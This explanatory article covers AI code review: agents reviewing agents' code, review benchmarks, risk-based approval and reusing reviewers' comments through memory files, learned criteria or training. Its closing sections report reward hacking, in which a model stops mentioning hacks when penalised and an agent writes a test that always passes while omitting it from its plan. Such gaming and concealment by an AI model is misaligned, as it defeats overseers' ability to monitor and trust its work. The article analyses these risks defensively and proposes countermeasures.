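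Today's coding agents can do more with the same comment. After a reviewer submits comments in Claude Code's desktop app, the agent can search the repository, change several files and run the tests before it returns a new diff. The comment about the export requires an agent that can work across files, because the reviewer attached it to one file but wants changes in others.

Copilot's code review reverses the roles, with the AI writing the comments and a developer deciding what to do about them. According to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026), the developer applies a suggested change, for which Copilot writes the commit message, or fixes the problem some other way. Copilot then reviews the code again and marks the comment as resolved if the new commit addresses it. This keeps the list of open comments short, but a comment also drops off the list if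 Copilot wrongly decides that a commit has fixed the problem. For a serious fault, it makes sense for a person to check the edit before the comment is marked as resolved.

### More changes than people can read

Commenting on a diff requires someone to read it, and agents produce diffs faster than people can read them. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which had an interest in the results. Half said that each developer was opening at least 25 percent more pull requests since adopting AI tools, and 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Forty-seven percent said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote.

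Some teams respond by not reading the code, often without having decided to. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3 percent. Osmani thinks reviewers couldn't keep up, and merging unread code gradually became normal. Osmani warns that Faros sells products in this market.

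Many teams now have AI read the code too. Copilot alone accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

### How the Claude Code team reviews its own code

One of the more detailed accounts of such a process comes from Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. It is the developer's own account of its own product, on a blog that promotes that product, and nobody outside has checked the figures. Claude writes about 90 percent of Claude Code's code. Each change goes through six layers of checks:

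| Layer | What happens |
|---|---|
| Verification before the pull request | Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags suspicious code). A second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context. |
| Required automatic checks | Software checks types and style, runs tests on several platforms and builds the product. A failure blocks the merge. |
| AI code review | Several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and the remaining findings appear in order of severity. |
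| Security review | A separate pass looks for security problems. Open findings from this or the AI code review block the merge. |
| Approval | A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from no one, one person or two. Some parts of the code always need a person. |
| Merge queue and feature flags | The checks run again on the latest version of the code. New features start behind switches, and Anthropic's employees use them first. |

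If a fault gets through all six, the team can turn off the feature or revert the change. The author and an on-call engineer watch each release for problems.

The reviewing agent in the first layer starts with a fresh context that leaves out the conversation in which the code was written, so it is less likely to pick up the first agent's mistaken assumptions. It may still share the first agent's blind spots if both use the same model.

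People take part in review mainly at the approval stage, and less than they used to. When Anthropic launched its automated reviewer, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* stated that the tool wouldn't approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". By then, the tool had raised the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments from 16 to 54 percent. By October, the team's classifier could let a change through without human approval.

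The team aims to spend as little human time on review as possible without causing more reverts or incidents. It wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. To measure this, it tracks how many people approve each change, how many comments they write and how long the change waits for them.

Fewer human comments therefore count as better. That is reasonable for a remark about a misspelt name, which a linter could have caught. But the comment "90 days, as we promise on the help page" supplies information that no automatic check had. The number of comments also falls when people stop reading carefully, as may have happened with the reviewers who approved more and more of the agents' pull requests, so a low number is a good sign only if other evidence shows that the code is sound.

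The team relies on reverts and incidents for that. From June to September, it more than doubled the number of merged pull requests, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 percent, the team would have reverted 20 percent more pull requests (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The models and the product also changed during those months, so the figures don't show how much the review process contributed.

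A revert rate also misses some faults. The team can switch off a faulty feature or fix it in a later change, and neither necessarily counts as a revert. A slow fault like the 30-day rule could take a month to show up.

Osmani, Lunt and Wang acknowledge that code review has a second purpose, spreading knowledge of the code within a team. If a change involves only its author, no colleague learns about it from the review.

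### How many faults automated reviewers find

GitHub's *ReviewBench* (2026) introduced an open benchmark for automated code review in October. When Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes, queried the leaderboard on 11 October, the top entry was GitHub's own Copilot reviewer at its Balanced setting. It found 26 percent of the confirmed issues, and 87.8 percent of the problems it reported were real. Both figures come only from Foma's note, so they are provisional.

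If they are right, a project with 100 real issues would get about 30 comments from this reviewer (26 ÷ 0.878 ≈ 29.6). Of these, 26 would point to real issues and about four would be false alarms. The other 74 issues would get no comment. A developer could trust most of the comments, but a lack of comments would be very weak evidence that the code has no issues.

*GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2 percent of critical bugs on ReviewBench, at $3 per review. The best single-model arrangement caught 61.3 percent. These percentages cover only critical bugs, while Foma's covers all confirmed issues, so they don't show that automated review improved from 26 to 66 percent in two months.

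GitHub also tested its three settings on real pull requests:

| Setting | AI reviewers | Issues caught, as estimated by GitHub | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4, who vote | 57% | $0.19 | About 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 3, plus one that checks their findings | 61% | $1.18 | About 4 minutes |
| Max | 8, plus one that checks their findings | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

The comparison is rough because Max ran only on internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, while the other two also ran on outside projects. The figures are also estimates, because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real pull request.

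The settings use several reviewers because separate runs find different bugs. If a reviewer finds a certain bug 60 percent of the time, the chance that it finds the bug at least once is 84 percent in two independent runs and 94 percent in three. *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026) gives the general formula as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of finding the bug in one run and *n* is the number of runs. Runs of the same model aren't fully independent because they tend to overlook the same bugs, and GitHub found that the benefit shrinks after the third run. GitHub therefore mixes models from different companies. In the academic benchmark *SWR-Bench*, combining several reviews also improved results by up to 44 percent on a score that balances missed issues against false alarms.

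More reviewers also produce more false alarms. Voting removes many of them by dropping any finding that too few reviewers report, but it removes subtle bugs too. Suppose four reviewers work independently and a finding needs two votes. A bug that each reviewer finds 60 percent of the time gets at least two votes 82 percent of the time. If each finds it only 20 percent of the time, at least one of the four notices it 59 percent of the time, but it gets two votes only 18 percent of the time. A missing filter in a file that isn't in the diff could easily be a bug of this kind.

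The more expensive settings have another agent check each finding instead. In GitHub's example, one of three reviewers warned that a program would crash if a product was missing. The checking agent could open a file outside the diff, see that the program already handled missing products, and drop the warning. An agent that can open other files could also find the unfiltered export.

It would have much more trouble with the 30-day rule, because nothing in the repository contradicts the code unless the promise to customers is written somewhere the agent can read. So as automated reviewers get better at finding bugs, people may do more good by commenting on plans. Foma quotes the head of a team at the software company Linear, who has already stopped reading diffs line by line and now considers whether a change fits the system and solves the right problem. A reviewer can judge much of that from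 a plan before any code exists.

### Matching the review to the stakes

Both people and automated reviewers miss things, so teams have to decide which changes deserve the most attention. Osmani argues that this depends on how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will be in use, and how many people need to understand it. Someone who runs Karakeep on a home server for one person could rely on tests and skim the diff that adds recoverable delete. A company with thousands of customers has more reason to read every line that can permanently delete a bookmark. Osmani also co-wrote the Claude Code team's account, so the two sources aren't independent.

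Vercel, a web hosting company, has tested a simple version of this idea. Its classifier reads each pull request's diff, title and description and labels the request high or low risk. According to Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, a human must always review changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure. Changes to styling, documentation and tests can merge without human review, as can refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

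Vercel reports that it reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review during the trial, and two of the 513 that people reviewed. With zero reverts in 671, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. The unreviewed changes also merged faster, after a median of half an hour instead of 2.3 hours. This is good evidence that review added little for these changes, at least as measured by reverts.

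The trial gives less reason for confidence about the risky changes. One change to how the site redirects visitors caused an incident and had to be reverted. The classifier had labelled it high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

A classifier that reads the diff can also underrate a change that is dangerous because of what it leaves out, such as a new page that looks like an ordinary interface change but doesn't filter out deleted bookmarks.

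GitHub applies the same principle to automated review. Its *Copilot code review effort levels are generally available* (2026) recommends a light review for small fixes and a deeper one for complex or security-sensitive code. In November, its *Copilot code review* (2026) added a setting that determines the review depth for each pull request.

When automated reviewers read a change first, Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* has people check whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. A reviewer could then notice that the export still includes deleted bookmarks, which the plan ruled out. The 30-day rule would pass, because the code implements it as the plan intended.

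## Can comments on one plan improve the next?

A reviewer who changes "30 days" to "90 days, as we promise on the help page" gives the agent a fact that isn't in the repository. If nothing saves the correction, the next agent that plans to delete old data may make the same mistake, and someone has to notice it again.

There are three ways to reuse comments on a plan. A tool can save a comment as an instruction that the agent reads before later tasks. A model can read many comments and write out the criteria behind them. Or an AI company can train a model on the comments. A developer can delete a saved instruction in seconds or edit a list of criteria, but finding and removing something a model has learned in training is much harder.

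### Saving a correction for next time

AgentClick, the review tool that shows plans as step cards, saves feedback in a file called MEMORY.md when a user edits or deletes part of a draft and gives a reason. The agent takes this feedback into account in later sessions. The model itself doesn't change, so the benefit depends on the agent reading the right line and acting on it, and agents don't always follow standing instructions.

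The reason matters more here than in a single review. Suppose a reviewer deletes "Empty the trash automatically after 30 days" without explanation. At least three lessons fit the deletion:

- This project should never delete data automatically.
- The agent shouldn't add features that nobody requested.
- Thirty days is too short.

Each lesson would change the next plan differently, although the step is gone from the current plan whichever lesson the reviewer had in mind. A reason as short as "nobody asked for this" is enough to choose between them.

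In an email example from Zhuang and colleagues, a user asked the agent to rewrite a paragraph with emoji and in a lighter style, and the agent wrote its reply to the next email in the same style without being asked. They present this as a success, and for that user it may have been. But the request was about one reply, and the same style could have been inappropriate if the next email had been a customer complaint. The example also doesn't clearly test the memory file, because the agent was still connected to the same review and may have relied on the request from a few minutes before.

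### When a remark about one plan becomes a rule

A stored rule has to fit most later plans to be worth keeping. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a rule saves the reviewer one minute when it fits a plan and wastes ten when it doesn't, because the agent builds the wrong thing. If *p* is the share of later plans that the rule fits, it saves time overall only when *p* × 1 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 10, so *p* must be above about 91 percent. Few comments on one step of one plan would fit that often if the agent applied them to every later plan.

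Narrowing the rule raises *p*. For the 90-day comment, a useful entry might look like this (the content and layout are invented):

```
Rule:      Keep deleted bookmarks for 90 days.
Applies:   the version we host for customers, not home servers
Reason:    the help page promises it
Source:    comment on "30 days", recoverable delete, round 1
Recheck:   when the help page changes
```

An inline comment supplies the source line, because its anchor ties it to a passage in a particular version of the plan. If the correction were typed into a chat, someone would have to reconstruct that link. The last line matters because the facts in a memory file can go out of date. If the company later promises 60 days, the agent will keep planning for 90, and the reviewer may trust that figure because it came from a colleague's correction.

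AgentClick lets users inspect the stored entries, review proposed changes before the tool saves them, and choose which files the agent loads. These controls are a sensible protection against bad rules, but they give reviewers one more thing to approve at the end of a review, when reviewers are probably least inclined to read closely.

### Turning many comments into criteria

Twenty similar comments are much stronger evidence of a general rule than a single comment. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could work out a reviewer's criteria from accumulated inline comments. Each example consists of a document, a passage in it and the comment on that passage.

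The method starts by having a model read the comments and write a first list of criteria. Each criterion has four parts: when it applies, what concern to raise and in how much detail, how it differs from similar criteria, and some example passages with their comments. The model then tests and improves the list in a loop:

1. It gets a document, a passage and the current criteria, and predicts what the reviewer wrote about the passage. It also names the criteria it used.
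2. A model acting as judge compares the prediction with the real comment and scores it from 0 to 10.
3. The model revises the list using these results. It can add a missing criterion, split one that is too broad, clarify when one applies, or merge duplicates.

After ten rounds, the researchers kept the version that did best on a separate set of documents and tested it on documents that had played no part in the process. The judge gave these average scores:

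| Comments to predict | No criteria | Three similar past comments | First list of criteria | Refined list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals (real comments) | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Essays (real comments) | 7.98 | 8.39 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Medical chats (generated comments) | 6.62 | 7.08 | 6.72 | 7.31 |
| Six specialist fields (generated comments) | 1.41 | 2.88 | 3.91 | 4.15 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 2.90 | 3.97 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

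The average rises by about two points, but most of the rise comes from the six specialist fields. In those fields, a model wrote both the documents and the comments, and it based the comments on an existing list of criteria, so there was a clear list to recover. With real comments, the refined criteria added only 0.42 points for proposals and 0.73 for essays. The proposal result is especially uncertain because the test used 43 comments on three proposals and scores varied by about half a point between runs.

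Real reviewers' comments may be harder to summarise because many apply to only one document. One reviewer asked why a student's proposal called for 50 participants from each profession, which seemed unrealistic for a bachelor's thesis. A criterion that students should justify their sample sizes keeps part of that comment, but whether 50 is too many depends on the kind of project. Some of the learned criteria mention a bachelor's thesis and would be too strict or too lenient for other work.

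Besides predicting comments, the criteria were still useful for revising drafts. In the six specialist fields, Yoshida and colleagues had a model revise poor drafts for three rounds and counted how many more items on the original list each draft satisfied. Drafts gained an average of 3.41 items without criteria, 4.03 with the first list and 4.30 with the refined one. In education and cybersecurity, the criteria made almost no difference.

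None of the nine tasks involved an agent's plan. The method is always given the passage to comment on, so it learns what to write but not which passages need a comment, which is a hard part of plan review. Criteria could still help with faults that reviewers overlook. If reviewers have repeatedly asked for changes to search, the list might include "a plan that hides records from users covers lists, search and exports". An agent could check its draft against that criterion before anyone reads it. The reviewer can also read the list and delete a bad criterion, which isn't possible with a trained model.

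### Training on marked passages

Companies have long used people's judgements to train language models, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare whole answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and gives each new answer a single score. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A single score is a poor guide when the answer is long. If a twelve-step plan scores low because of step 9, the score doesn't show which step was at fault, and training needs many more examples to isolate the problem.

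Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, gave the model a score after each segment instead. Their simplest experiment trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write less toxic text. A toxicity detector rated the text so far from 0 to 1 after every sentence, and the reward for a sentence was the rating before it minus the rating after it. Here is how that works for three sentences, with invented ratings and a starting value of 0:

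| Sentence | Toxicity of the text so far | Reward for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.55 | +0.05 |

The rewards add up to −0.55. The single-score version gives 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 at the end, which differs only by the constant 1. Both versions therefore rank texts in the same order overall, but the first has the advantage of showing the model that sentence 2 caused the problem.

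The researchers generated four texts per prompt and recorded the most toxic. Its average toxicity rating was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with a single score and 0.081 after training with sentence scores. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence scores, but the detector had to run more often.

A second experiment used human feedback on answers to factual questions. Workers marked irrelevant or false passages and noted missing information. This took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing whole answers, and workers agreed with one another more. They often chose different boundaries for the same error but mostly agreed on whether a sentence contained one. For comments on plans, this suggests training on whole steps rather than on the exact words a reviewer selected.

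Comments from ordinary plan reviews would still be worse training data. Wu and colleagues told their workers to look for every error, while a developer comments selectively and may not have read the rest. A training method that treats every step without a comment as good would reward the faults that reviewers overlook. A comment can also be anchored in the wrong place. The comment on "keep the row" asked for a change to search that affected the restore step too, so a penalty on the selected step would miss part of the problem. A score also leaves out the most useful part of a good comment. For example, a penalty on "30 days" doesn't teach the model about the promise on the help page. A memory file is a better place for a fact specific to one company anyway.

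### Learning not to mention it

Training on comments could also teach an agent to write plans that draw fewer objections without changing what it does. The best evidence for this concern comes from models' written reasoning, the text they produce while working towards an answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that only works on the tests.

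Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over a small training run, hacking-related words became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent as the signs of them. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and did not mention 11. By the end there would have been 126, with about 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while anyone who only counted suspicious words would have thought the model had greatly improved. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout. This is good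 evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the mention rate, although the runs were small and not part of any released model.

Anthropic has also made this mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company reported that a technical error had exposed about 8 percent of its models' reasoning to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

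Applying this to plans is an inference, because Google's case concerned reasoning. The argument is that a plan, like written reasoning, lets people see what a model is about to do, and a penalty for what it reveals can make it reveal less. Suppose an agent tends to replace a slow test with one that always passes, and training penalises any step that reviewers object to:

| What the agent does | Do reviewers object to the plan? | Is the finished work faulty? |
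|---|---|---|
| Includes the fake test in the plan and writes it | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves it out of the plan and writes it | No | Yes |
| Writes a real test | No | No |

If the score depends only on objections, the last two rows earn the same reward. Feedback on passages could make this worse, because it shows the model which sentence to leave out.

The risk may be smaller for plans. Many comments ask the agent to add something, such as a test or a missing case, and an agent can't satisfy those by writing less. (It can promise the test and never write it, as happened after several native plans in the Waypoint trial.) Comparing the plan with the diff can also reveal some omissions later.

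But the damage may not stop at the plan. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that training a model only on its final output can still make its reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may make its reasoning look safe as well. Also, because the output follows from the reasoning, training reinforces safe-looking reasoning when it leads to a rewarded output. A plan is an output in this sense. If the same thing happened with plans, an agent could also stop mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning, one of the places where a monitoring system might have caught it. Two countermeasures tested in the paper made the reasoning easier to monitor without making the models worse at their tasks in two of the three settings.

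A company that wants to train on comments can reduce the risk by basing most of the reward on the finished work, checked by software the agent can't modify, and by never scoring an agent lower for disclosing a problem than for hiding it. Before and after training, it should also count the changes that appear in the diff but not in the plan. If that count rises while reviewers write fewer comments, the agent has probably learned to leave things out of its plans.
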